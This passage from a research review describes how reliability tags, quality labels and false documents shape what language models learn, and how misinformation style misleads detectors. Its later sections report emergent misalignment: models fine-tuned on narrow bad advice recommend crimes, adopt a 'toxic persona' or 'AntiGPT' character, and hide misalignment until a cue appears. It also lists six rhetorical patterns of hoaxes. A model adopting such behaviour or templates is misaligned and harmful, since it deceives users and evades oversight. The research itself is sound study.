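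Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the unreliable tag never did. A definition tagged unreliable might identify "abc" as Socrates, while the answers about abc described someone who had lived in the United Kingdom. Definitions and questions were separate training examples, so the model had to connect them across documents.

The second stage contained only definitions, with new aliases and new people. Among definitions with the two familiar tags, half had the reliable tag and half the unreliable one, but this time all of them were correct. No questions or answers showed whether a definition was right, so the tag was the only clue. The researchers then tested the model on questions about the new aliases, and it answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. This means that the first stage had changed how much the model learnt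 from new text.

The researchers describe the differences as "small but significant", and they repeated the main experiment with 20 random seeds. The differences were larger when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias than when they asked about the person's life. They found the same effect in several other models, including Llama 2 7B. In Pythia, it first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters.

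The tags' effect depended on how consistently they predicted reliability. When half the definitions with each tag were correct, the model did not distinguish between the tags. When the tags were right 95% of the time, it relied more on the tag than on whether a definition agreed with the answers. It absorbed the occasional wrong definition with the reliable tag more strongly than a correct one with the unreliable tag. By analogy, a model might readily learn a hoax from a source that is usually accurate.

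### Why the tags worked, and how well

To explain the effect, Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked at gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the model, that gives the direction in which changing the weights alters the loss on a text fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way to reduce that loss. The researchers compared the gradient of a definition, g_d, with the gradient of a question and answer about the same alias, g_q, using cosine similarity:

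cos(g_d, g_q) = (g_d · g_q) / (|g_d| |g_q|)

A value near 1 means that a weight change which helps the model predict the definition also helps it answer the question, while a value near 0 means that the change helps little with the answer. After the first stage, the similarity was higher for new definitions with the reliable tag. The same amount of training on a definition could therefore change the model's answers more if the tag had been reliable earlier in training.

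The researchers also considered whether the model remembers the tag and discounts the definition when it answers. They trained simple classifiers to detect from the model's activations which tag a definition had carried. The classifiers failed with the usual word order, so the model probably did not look up the tag when answering. They still have no conclusive explanation of the effect.

Several results limit how far a developer could rely on such tags:

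- In the first stage, the model partly absorbed definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the answers contradicted every one of them.
- On direct questions about names, definitions with a completely new tag did better than those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this, and it did not happen when they combined the two stages.
- The effect mostly disappeared if the person's name came before the alias. Models often fail to learn "B is A" from "A is B", and changing the order of the definition probably caused the same problem here.

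Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a model on definitions alone, with "is" and "is not" in place of the random tags. The model learnt the "is" statements better when tested on the most direct question, the person's name, but not when tested on less direct questions about attributes such as the country where the person had lived.

All of these experiments used artificial data in which each tag appeared with information about many people, alongside repeated evidence of the tag's reliability. A notice that appears only on documents about one hoax lacks both that range of subjects and that repeated evidence.

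### Quality tags in pretraining

Developers have also used labels during pretraining, on a much larger scale. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) traces the practice to CTRL, a 2019 model whose training documents began with codes for features such as their source. A user could choose a code to steer what the model wrote.

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues applied the idea to quality by adding scores based on human preferences to pretraining text. According to *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), this reduced toxic output even when the prompt contained no score. The same paper describes 2024 work by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which a special token on "junk" documents helped a model use its limited capacity for more valuable text. It also notes that researchers lacked a clear account of how such labels affect a model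 when they are present in pretraining but absent in use. This is also the situation with warnings on false documents.

*Introspective X Training* (2026) compared tagging poor text with removing it. It gave each document a quality tag and trained models on the top one, two or three quality tiers, or on everything. The filtered sets also kept their tags. Keeping the poorer text with its tags gave better results overall than leaving it out. Training on only the top tier lowered scores on both benchmarks once training passed about 10^21 arithmetic operations, probably because the model repeated the same small set of documents too often.

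The choice of tag at test time also mattered. Any tag except "low" improved performance compared with using no tag, and "medium-high" worked best.

These results suggest that a model can benefit from poor text when labels distinguish it from better text. The conditions are much more favourable than those for a warned hoax, because documents at every quality level carry a tag and users can request a better level in the prompt. Quality also differs from truth, since a false article can be fluent and well organised. Higher benchmark scores do not show whether the model has learnt false claims from its low-quality documents. Removing the text may still be better for a developer who wants to keep something out of a model, and *Introspective X Training* cites earlier work in which filtering suppressed unwanted capabilities.

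### A tag that turns belief on

Sutradhar and Roger trained a model with both contrast and many examples. Their label marked claims the model should believe, the opposite of a warning. They wanted a single model that would treat any claim inside a "facts" tag in its prompt as true, so that they wouldn't have to train a new model for every false belief they wanted to study.

A masked tag before each training document contained the claim that the document supported. The main model, based on Qwen3-8B, trained on nearly 500,000 documents. They covered 1,025 false claims, and the researchers added some documents about true claims so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

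They also included about 29,000 chat examples. Many of these were ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant claim, and the original model supplied the answers. These examples showed the model, by contrast, how to respond when the tag should make no difference.

The researchers tested the model on claims that were not in its training data. They counted an answer towards the belief rate only if it treated the claim as true without mentioning the tag or prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

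Models trained on more claims were also trained on more documents, because each claim had 100 documents. A separate experiment suggests that the variety of claims mattered more than the amount of text. With 40 claims, increasing the documents per claim from 1 to 500 raised the rate only from 0.21 to 0.32. This experiment used different test claims and no chat examples, so the comparison is rough.

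The chat examples were important for confining the effect to prompts with the tag. Without them, the models gave answers that fitted false claims even when the prompt had no tag, at rates of 0.56 to 0.77 depending on the learning rate (the size of each training step), compared with 0.10 for ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning. Every document came with a tag, so the data did not determine how the model should behave without one, which is the problem described at the start of the section. Even the final recipe needed a low learning rate, because higher ones produced belief without the tag.

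The method also worked less well outside its training conditions. On 50 claims from two public datasets, the belief rate rose from about 0.16 with 100 training claims to about 0.6 with 4,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, mostly learnt to follow the tag openly. It acted on the tagged claims about 90% of the time, but no more than 20% of its answers did so without citing the prompt.

When a user twice challenged a tagged claim, the 8-billion-parameter model still affirmed it at the end of 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained on documents about a single claim were more likely to keep affirming it when challenged.

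A label can control whether a model treats a claim as true, and the effect can extend to new claims. But the label in this experiment works while the model is reading a prompt. The experiment did not test whether a "false" label would stop a model from absorbing a document during later training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' second stage comes closer to testing this, and it found only a small effect.

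### Telling real things from invented ones

Training on a large number of false claims might also weaken a model's general sense of what is real. To check this, Sutradhar and Roger used the real-or-fictional test mentioned earlier, which comes from Nutter and colleagues, in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026). The researchers start the model's answer with "It is" and measure how likely the next word is to be "real" or "fictional":

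p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

They average p(e) over three wordings of the question and three system prompts. Each fictional entity is paired with a real one of the same type, such as the invented Ondari River with the real Irrawaddy River. Separation is the gap between the average for real entities and the average for fictional ones, so a preference for the word "real", which would raise both, cancels out.

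The results for newly invented entities were:

| Model | Average p(e), real entities | Average p(e), invented entities | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on documents about one claim, average of 25 models | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained on many claims with the "facts" tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

Separation fell entirely because the models accepted more invented things as real. Their confidence in the real entities stayed high, and they still recognised famous fiction such as Hogwarts well, with a separation of 0.925 or more. Documents that confidently describe things that do not exist seem to make a model more willing to accept other unfamiliar names.

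The model with the tag kept much more of its original separation, but the tag may not be the only reason. That model also trained on thousands of ordinary answers from the original model, which could have preserved that separation. The models trained on single claims had no such examples.

Nutter and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on synthetic documents with and without a masked tag, a neutral marker that did not indicate whether the text was true. Without the tag, the model gave known fictional entities a 51.7% probability of being real and made-up ones 58.8%. With the tag on every document, the figures fell to 25.7% and 27.7%.

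The main method, grafting, transfers what a model has learnt from one saved version to another. With grafting, adding the tag reduced the figure for known fiction from 29.9% to 16.0% and the figure for made-up entities from 23.2% to 9.7%.

The tag also made the models show less of what the documents were written to teach. Nutter and colleagues consider this a drawback because they wanted the training to take effect, but it would help a developer who wanted to train a model on false documents without the model adopting their claims. The tag would not guarantee that result. Slocum and colleagues used a similar masked tag in their main experiments, and their models still believed the false claims, though the tag made the models less likely to bring them up unprompted.

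## How models learn the style of misinformation

Training on false articles exposes a model to their style as well as their claims. Many health hoaxes share features such as an excited headline, an invented specialist and a study that nobody can find. A model that has learnt to predict those features could use them both to write new hoaxes and to recognise hoaxes it has never seen.

### Recognising and producing a style

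Bayes' rule shows how the two abilities are connected. It gives the probability that an article is false, given its text:

p(false | text) = p(text | false) × p(false) / p(text)

A model fine-tuned only on false articles learns to estimate p(text | false), the probability of a text among false articles, because its total loss on an article is the negative log of the probability it assigns to that article. Sampling from the model one token at a time then generates new false articles.

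A detector also needs to know how likely the text is among true articles. A developer could fine-tune a second model on true articles and compare the two losses:

log [p(false | text) / p(true | text)] = log [p(false) / p(true)] + L_true − L_false

L_true and L_false are the losses on a given text of the models trained on true and false articles, respectively. If L_false is lower, the text is more like the false articles, and the probability that it is false goes up. But the comparison responds to any difference between the two training sets, including topic, length and publisher, so it measures falsehood only to the extent that those differences correlate with falsehood.

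Suppose that 200 of 1,000 articles are false. A sensational style appears in 80% of the false articles and 10% of the true ones, so 160 false articles and 80 true ones are sensational. A sensational article therefore has a 67% chance of being false. The table shows what happens when someone rewrites the articles without changing their claims. The last column gives the accuracy of a detector that calls every sensational article false and every other article true.

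| Articles | Sensational share of false articles | Sensational share of true articles | Probability that a sensational article is false | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 10% | 0.67 | 88% |
| False articles rewritten calmly | 10% | 10% | 0.20 | 74% |
| False articles rewritten calmly, true ones sensationally | 10% | 80% | 0.03 | 18% |

In the second row, the probability has fallen to 0.20, the share of false articles in the whole collection, so the style doesn't help identify false articles. The detector does worse than one that calls every article true, which would be right 80% of the time. In the third row, articles in that style are less likely than average to be false, and the detector is wrong about most articles.

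Writing misinformation can require more knowledge of its style than recognising it does. If sensational wording is enough to separate false articles from true ones, a classifier doesn't need to learn how a hoax introduces its expert or builds its argument. A model trained to write whole articles has to predict all of that. Training a model to predict the text of a false article could therefore teach it much more of the style than training it to label the article "false".

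### Six patterns

Raza and colleagues argue that false claims share six patterns of language. The examples below apply their list to the beetroot claim.

| Pattern | How it misleads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged assertion | Suggests support without committing to a claim | "Some experts believe beetroot juice can restore sight" |
| False presupposition | Takes a false premise for granted | "When did opticians admit that beetroot works?" |
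| Invented citation | Imitates scholarly evidence | "According to a Stanford study", when no such study exists |
| Emotive amplification | Replaces evidence with strong feeling | "The SHOCKING cure your optician is hiding" |
| False balance | Presents a fringe view as equally credible | "Most doctors recommend glasses, but others favour beetroot" |
| Misleading timing | Implies a cause from the order of events | "Weeks after she started drinking the juice, her sight improved" |

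They argue that these patterns recur in health, politics and science, and that models learn them from web text as reusable templates. If so, removing the beetroot claim from the training data would leave the templates in place. However, their experiments measured only how often models rejected false claims and their scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. They did not measure how often the patterns appear in text that models write.

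Most of the patterns are also easier to produce than to recognise. An invented citation can look exactly like a real one, and a reader can tell them apart only by searching for the study. Hedges such as "some experts believe" also appear in careful science reporting, and an honest article may also report that one event followed another. Only emotive amplification is usually recognisable from the wording alone. A model could learn to write all six patterns without learning any of the facts it would need to tell an honest use from a misleading one.

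### Machine authorship and falsehood

An early experiment seemed to show that the best generator of fake news is also the best detector. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained a model called Grover on 120 gigabytes of news from 5,000 websites. Each article came with its website, date, authors and headline. Given a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", Grover could write the article in the style of a chosen website.

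In the Grover study, people rated propaganda articles and Grover's versions of them, written from the same headlines and other details. Grover's versions averaged 2.42 out of 3 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.19 for the originals. Raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the scores mostly reflect style. Grover's training had no true-or-false labels, and the model's main effect on propaganda was to make it sound more like ordinary news.

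Grover's developers then trained it as a classifier on 5,000 machine-written articles and 5,000 written by people. It identified the articles of the largest Grover generator with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best existing detectors. Some of this gap came from size, because the 92% classifier had 1.5 billion parameters and the other detectors had at most 355 million. Among classifiers with about 350 million parameters, Grover scored 79.5%, GPT-2 70.1% and BERT 68.0%.

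The classifier in this test sorted articles by whether a person or a machine wrote them, not by whether they were true. Grover's sampling method excluded the least likely words at each step, while people sometimes use such words. Zellers and colleagues suggest that Grover was good at detecting its own articles because it could best identify this cut-off. This skill helps catch machine-written hoaxes only if people write most honest articles.

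Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested what happens when honest writers use language models too. Stylometry is the analysis of writing style, often to identify an author. They gave Grover news articles from CNN, asked it questions about them and had people mark its answers as true or false. They then fine-tuned the Grover classifier on articles that each had one of these answers added.

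The classifier told false answers from true ones with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common class. This modest result partly reflected length, since false answers tended to be longer. On answers of up to ten words, accuracy fell to 62%. The classifier was 83% accurate at telling Grover's answers from human ones in the same format. In an easier test, it detected a single machine-written sentence in a human article 95% of the time.

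In a second test, the researchers took articles from *The New York Times* and reversed the meaning of some statements by adding or removing words such as "not". These changes left the style almost untouched, so detecting them required knowing or looking up the facts. The classifier scored 53%, close to guessing, with two changes per article and only 65% with ten. In the test with Grover's answers, a person who could consult other sources scored 0.84 on a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, and a person who could not scored 0.68. The classifier scored 0.71, about the same as the person without sources.

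*Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection* (2022) provides better evidence that producing misinformation can help with recognising it. Detectors trained on generated false articles containing specific propaganda techniques were substantially better at finding disinformation written by people than detectors trained on the output of earlier generators. Including the propaganda improved the training data. However, the generator and the detectors were separate models, so the experiment does not show that a model becomes a better detector by learning to write false articles itself.

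### Rewriting the style and keeping the claim

Language models have made it easy to change an article's style. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, asked one to rewrite false articles in the style of CNN and true articles in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. The last row of the worked example shows this situation. They tested 13 detectors on three collections of articles: PolitiFact, which covers politics; GossipCop, which covers celebrities; and Labeled Unreliable News (LUN).

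The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. Llama 2 13B's score on LUN fell the most, by 38 points, from 71 to about 33. RoBERTa, a smaller model fine-tuned for the task, lost 30 points on LUN and 11 on PolitiFact, but only 3 on GossipCop. The other fine-tuned detectors also lost little on GossipCop, perhaps because true and false celebrity stories already have similar styles.

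Wu and colleagues then trained a detector to ignore style. For each training article, a language model wrote one version in a calm tone, such as "neutral", and another in a tone such as "sensational". The training loss penalised wrong verdicts on the original article and differences between that verdict and those on the rewrites. A third part of the loss trained the detector to predict reasons for calling an article false, such as a lack of credible sources. The resulting detector, SheepDog, was much less affected by the style attacks. The rewrites worked by making each style common among both true and false articles, so style no longer helped to reduce the loss.

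A similar weakness affects detectors of conspiracy theories. Liu, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *ConspEmoLLM-v2*, point out that several of these detectors rely heavily on negative emotion, so a rewrite in a more positive tone may evade them. They too addressed the problem by adding rewritten examples to the training data. The same dependence on style can cause false alarms. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes earlier research in which detectors mistook real news for fake after a language model had paraphrased it.

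A detector trained on fake news might simply have learnt style from its training articles. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) ruled this out in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* by asking three general-purpose models to judge articles without training them for the task. They tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on the same three collections of articles.

Across four sets of rewritten articles, the models' accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original value. In all nine combinations of model and collection, the most damaging set lowered accuracy to below 50%, the level expected from guessing. Llama's accuracy on LUN, for example, fell from 87% to 37%. Its confidence closely matched its accuracy on the original articles but stayed near 95% on the rewritten ones. The models' confidence was therefore not a useful sign that they were likely to be wrong.

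Singh and colleagues also tested the models separately on the calm and sensational versions of the training articles that came with Wu and colleagues' collections. The objective and neutral versions did little harm to accuracy, and on GossipCop they slightly improved it. With the sensational and emotional versions, accuracy fell to between 58% and 83% of its original value. If the models had relied only on tone, they should have been unable to tell true from false when every article was calm. They must also have used something else, such as the claims or finer details of wording, which the sensational tone seems to have overridden.

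This suggests that general training had already taught the models to associate a sensational tone with falsehood. That conclusion is less certain because GPT-3.5 wrote all the rewrites, and its sensational articles may have been unusually alike. The sensational versions may also have been unfamiliar enough to harm the models' performance on any task. The researchers propose checking this by asking the models to identify the topic of the same articles, but have not yet done so. The three models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024, so recent larger ones may be harder to mislead.

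Models don't need obvious verbal cues to give false claims lower ratings. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate the credibility of fact-checked false claims and credible news items from 1 to 7. They rated the news items 2.1 to 2.4 points higher on average. The gap hardly changed when the researchers removed quotations, phrases naming a source and the names of US politicians from the false claims. The models could still have recognised the claims, or used other differences between the two sets.

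### Writing in the style on new topics

The detector studies show how models respond to a style in text they read, but not whether fine-tuning on misinformation makes a model write in that style about new subjects. A survey, *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), describes many studies in which researchers prompt a general-purpose model to write misinformation. These studies show what a model can already do when asked, which makes it hard to tell what further training would add.

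The closest experiment trained a model in the opposite direction. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) first asked models without any special training to write propaganda based on short statements from news articles. A classifier labelled 99% of the articles by GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those by Llama 3.1. GPT-4o appealed to fear about four times as often as human propagandists did.

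The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on pairs of articles about the same statement, one propagandistic and one not, and tested it on 250 statements outside the training data. They kept the same instruction to write propaganda, which they had left out of the training prompts. Separate classifiers counted five techniques: name-calling, loaded language, appeals to fear, flag-waving (playing on national feeling), and exaggeration or minimisation.

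| Training | What the model learnt from | Techniques per article | Articles classified as propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.1 | 77% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The calm articles only | 5.7 | 14% |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Both, with the calm article preferred | 5.3 | 28% |
| Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) | Both, with an added term favouring the calm article | 1.8 | 10% |

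Fine-tuning can thus change a model's persuasive style on topics outside the training set. Training on sensational articles might increase the same techniques, but the results don't establish that, partly because the original model already used them heavily. The techniques also overlap little with the six patterns. Loaded language and appeals to fear resemble emotive amplification, but none of the counted techniques corresponds to invented citations or false presuppositions. The classifiers also made mistakes, such as labelling an insult as name-calling when an article only quoted it.

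Other experiments did fine-tune models on falsehoods, but measured whether the answers were true. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns to group authors who share a style and a level of reliability into "personas". For example, a model might learn that formal public-health websites tend to be accurate on many subjects, and then use formality to predict what such a website would write about a new subject.

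"Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models" describes fine-tuning Alpaca, an early chat model, on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and testing it on the rest. Training on false answers reduced the share of truthful answers from 39% to 10%, and training on true answers raised it to 74%. The questions concerned unrelated facts, so the model could not have learnt the test answers from the training answers. Training on ordinary trivia or web questions did not improve truthfulness, so general practice at answering questions probably does not explain the gain. The researchers acknowledge a simpler explanation, that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false premise and "no" is often the right answer. Training on false answers may partly have taught the model to accept the premise.

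A classifier trained on Alpaca's activations could also predict whether an answer would be truthful before the model had written any of it, with an F1 score of about 65. The question must have contained clues, and Joshi and colleagues suggest these were its style or a false presupposition. This is some evidence that models represent at least one of the six patterns, although the classifier could have been using either kind of clue.

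To test the explanation in a simpler setting, they trained small models from scratch on arithmetic written by invented authors. Each operator had a correct and an incorrect meaning. In one dataset, two authors were usually right about every operator and two were usually wrong. In another, each author was reliable on a different set of operators. Only the first dataset had a group of generally truthful authors. When models were trained on it, a classifier could more easily predict from their activations whether their next answer would be correct. On the web, a shared style could similarly link authors who are unreliable about different things.

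*Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) used material closer to a real hoax. After fine-tuning on arguments for conspiracy theories and on answers that affirmed them, GPT-4 became less truthful, and the effect partly extended to conspiracy topics absent from training. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) studied behavioural traits more generally and found, across several model families, that a trait's rate in the training domain often predicts its rate in other domains. Both findings make it plausible that a misinformation style would carry over, but neither paper counted the six patterns.

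The evidence for learnt templates is indirect, because none of these studies fine-tuned a model on misinformation and then measured the six patterns in its articles on unseen topics. Such a test would need a comparison model trained on true articles about the same subjects, since any news training could change how often a model cites studies or quotes experts. It would also need a third model, trained on the same false claims in a calm style, to separate the effect of the claims from the effect of the wording. Many of the synthetic documents that Slocum and colleagues used took the form of textbooks and academic papers and still produced false beliefs, which shows that a model can learn false claims without the wording typical of misinformation.

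The researchers would have to ask for ordinary articles, since a request for propaganda brings out the style even in a model not trained on misinformation. They would also have to check the facts in the models' articles. Kanaan and colleagues asked four models to generate misleading stories and kept those that GPT-4o-mini, one of the four, judged credible and worth sharing. People audited 150 of these stories and classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, 8 as misleading and none as verifiably false. Counting suspicious phrases alone would therefore be a poor measure of how much false information a model had produced.

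## How false examples in one area affect behaviour in others

Fine-tuning on false health claims could also change what a model writes about money, cars or politics. In one such change, Alpaca became less truthful in Joshi and colleagues' experiments. Since 2025, researchers have also found that models fine-tuned on bad advice in a single field can recommend crimes and self-harm when asked about other things. This is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated questions.

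### From insecure code to bad advice

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code. Each reply in the training data contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, answered factual questions falsely and gave dangerous medical advice. According to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), about 20% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0% before the training.

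Bad advice is closer to misinformation than insecure code is. Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* summarises their results and reports that a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers were coherent (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025).

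That paper, from OpenAI, covers more subjects. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often absurd, for example advising people never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail.

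Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave them 44 test prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong advice in any of the eight fields produced misalignment, but training on correct advice did not. The degree of misalignment was similar across the fields and greater than that produced by insecure code. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained only on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

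The wrong answers came from a model instructed to be wrong, so they might have carried traces of those instructions. To check this, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on scores for its own answers. They rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, and it became misaligned in many of the fields they tried. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so traces in the text can't be the only cause of the misalignment.

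These tests check for malice, but a model can mislead people without it. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) measured dishonesty directly in Llama 3.1 8B. After training on severely incorrect medical answers, the model's deception rate was 34.46, compared with 22.16 after training on normal medical answers. Training on medical falsehoods might therefore make a model more deceptive on other subjects, even if it shows no malice.

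### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues mixed wrong and correct answers in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. For subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers, or 1,500 examples, were wrong. For insecure code, the threshold was 75%. Mixing in ordinary conversation can also dilute the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on Turner's three datasets, each mixed half and half with general chat. Only one, Qwen3-8B trained on financial advice, became significantly misaligned, at 18%.

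The effect also seemed easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. Its misalignment fell to 0.1% after 35 steps, about 120 examples by their count. Training it on correct health advice instead lowered misalignment to 0.5% in the same number of steps, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Correct examples from another field seem to reduce the broader misalignment more than they reduce the original tendency to write insecure code.

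Dubiński and colleagues later showed that both remedies can hide the problem. They trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested them on the usual questions, with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. That instruction was a cue from the training context and has nothing to do with whether an answer is harmful.

| Model | Share of insecure code | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
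|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Models trained on the insecure code first and the conversations afterwards, instead of on both together, showed the same pattern. Even with 10,000 such examples, they could pass the usual test but fail the one with the cue. Wang and colleagues had used far fewer examples and no cues, so their reversal may have been less complete than it looked.

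A topic can also be a cue for misaligned answers. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. Its score on TruthfulQA did not fall. By analogy, a model trained on a few vaccine hoaxes among many good answers might behave well until a user mentions vaccines.

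### Inferring the speaker

The leading explanation is that the model infers what kind of speaker would write the training answers and takes on that character. In pretraining, a model has to predict text by doctors, swindlers, satirists and villains. It can treat the next answer as coming from a mixture of them:

p(answer | question) = Σ_c p(c | question) × p(answer | question, c)

Suppose a reader is inferring what kind of adviser gave a set of answers. Bad advisers make up 1% of all advisers and give wrong answers 90% of the time, while ordinary advisers do so 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one wrong answer raises the probability that the adviser is bad from 1% to 15%, a second raises it to 77%, and a third to 98%. Even if all three answers were about brake fluid, the reader would now expect bad advice about investments too.

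Fine-tuning doesn't carry out this calculation, but the loss can push the model in the same direction. Giving more weight to the bad adviser makes all 6,000 wrong answers more likely at once, while learning each of them separately would take many unrelated changes. It also makes the bad adviser's other habits more likely, even though the training didn't target them.

Two more of Joshi and colleagues' results on truthfulness fit this account. Training Alpaca on true answers to 20% of the TruthfulQA questions worked as well as training it on 80%, which makes sense if the training selects a character the model already has. In another experiment, small models trained on arithmetic by reliable and unreliable authors computed both the true and the false answer before choosing one. Whichever author a model was imitating, a probe could read the true answer from its activations with 92% to 100% accuracy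 and the false one with 79% to 96%, compared with 24% to 48% for an unrelated answer. Fine-tuning might then only have to change which answer the model picks.

In one test, learning to answer falsely carried over to new material better than learning to answer truthfully did. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, training on false answers lowered Alpaca's truthfulness from 54% to 31%, while training on true answers raised it only to 59%, well within the margin of error.

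### Toxic and sarcastic characters

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations of a middle layer into 2.1 million features, then compared each feature's activity before and after training on wrong answers. To find which features controlled behaviour, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and used them to steer the model, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations as the model writes. They found ten features that made the original model misaligned when added and made the misaligned models behave better when subtracted.

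The strongest feature was one the researchers call the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training, especially those that ask the model to play someone else. In the main experiments, how much its activation rose distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one. It had already risen when only 5% of the training answers were bad, even though the behavioural test still showed no misalignment.

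Several of the other features concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and descriptions of "what not to do". These may matter more for misinformation than the toxic persona, because steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors, whereas steering with the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors. Obviously wrong advice in the training data tended to raise the sarcasm features, and subtly wrong advice raised one for understatement. Training on deadpan hoaxes could therefore push a model towards a different character than training on absurd ones.

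After reinforcement learning that rewarded inaccurate answers, o3-mini's written reasoning sometimes described the model as a character, either a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". This happened on far more prompts than it did with a version rewarded for accuracy.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models close to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

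However, a single bad character doesn't explain all the results. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and compared the models' behaviour with their descriptions of themselves. Some models that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, but others identified as aligned AI systems. Harmful models that identify as aligned don't fit a consistently bad character, though a dishonest character might make the same claim.

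How far the behaviour spreads also depends on the question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's activations on a test prompt before narrow training could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Together with the results on cues, this suggests that fine-tuning changes which character the model adopts in which context.

### Answers without grounds

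Older research offers a less dramatic explanation, which is that fine-tuning on unfamiliar claims may teach the model to assert things it has no grounds for, and this looks like dishonesty. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this using only true answers. They asked Google's PaLM 2 thousands of factual questions, many times each with different example questions in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

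Its accuracy on the test questions closely followed a linear formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learnt / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learnt / all examples)

If a model already knew half the facts in a dataset, it would score about 40.6% after learning only that half, and learning the unknown half as well would lower this to about 36.4%. The model learnt the unknown facts slowly, so most of the harm came late in training. When all the facts in the dataset were unknown, the model's accuracy on questions it had previously always answered correctly was 95.6% if training stopped at the best point, but 55.8% after 50 passes through the data.

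*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that when fine-tuned models are asked a question they can't answer, they imitate the answers they learnt from examples containing facts they didn't already know. Names from those answers also become more likely to appear in unrelated contexts.

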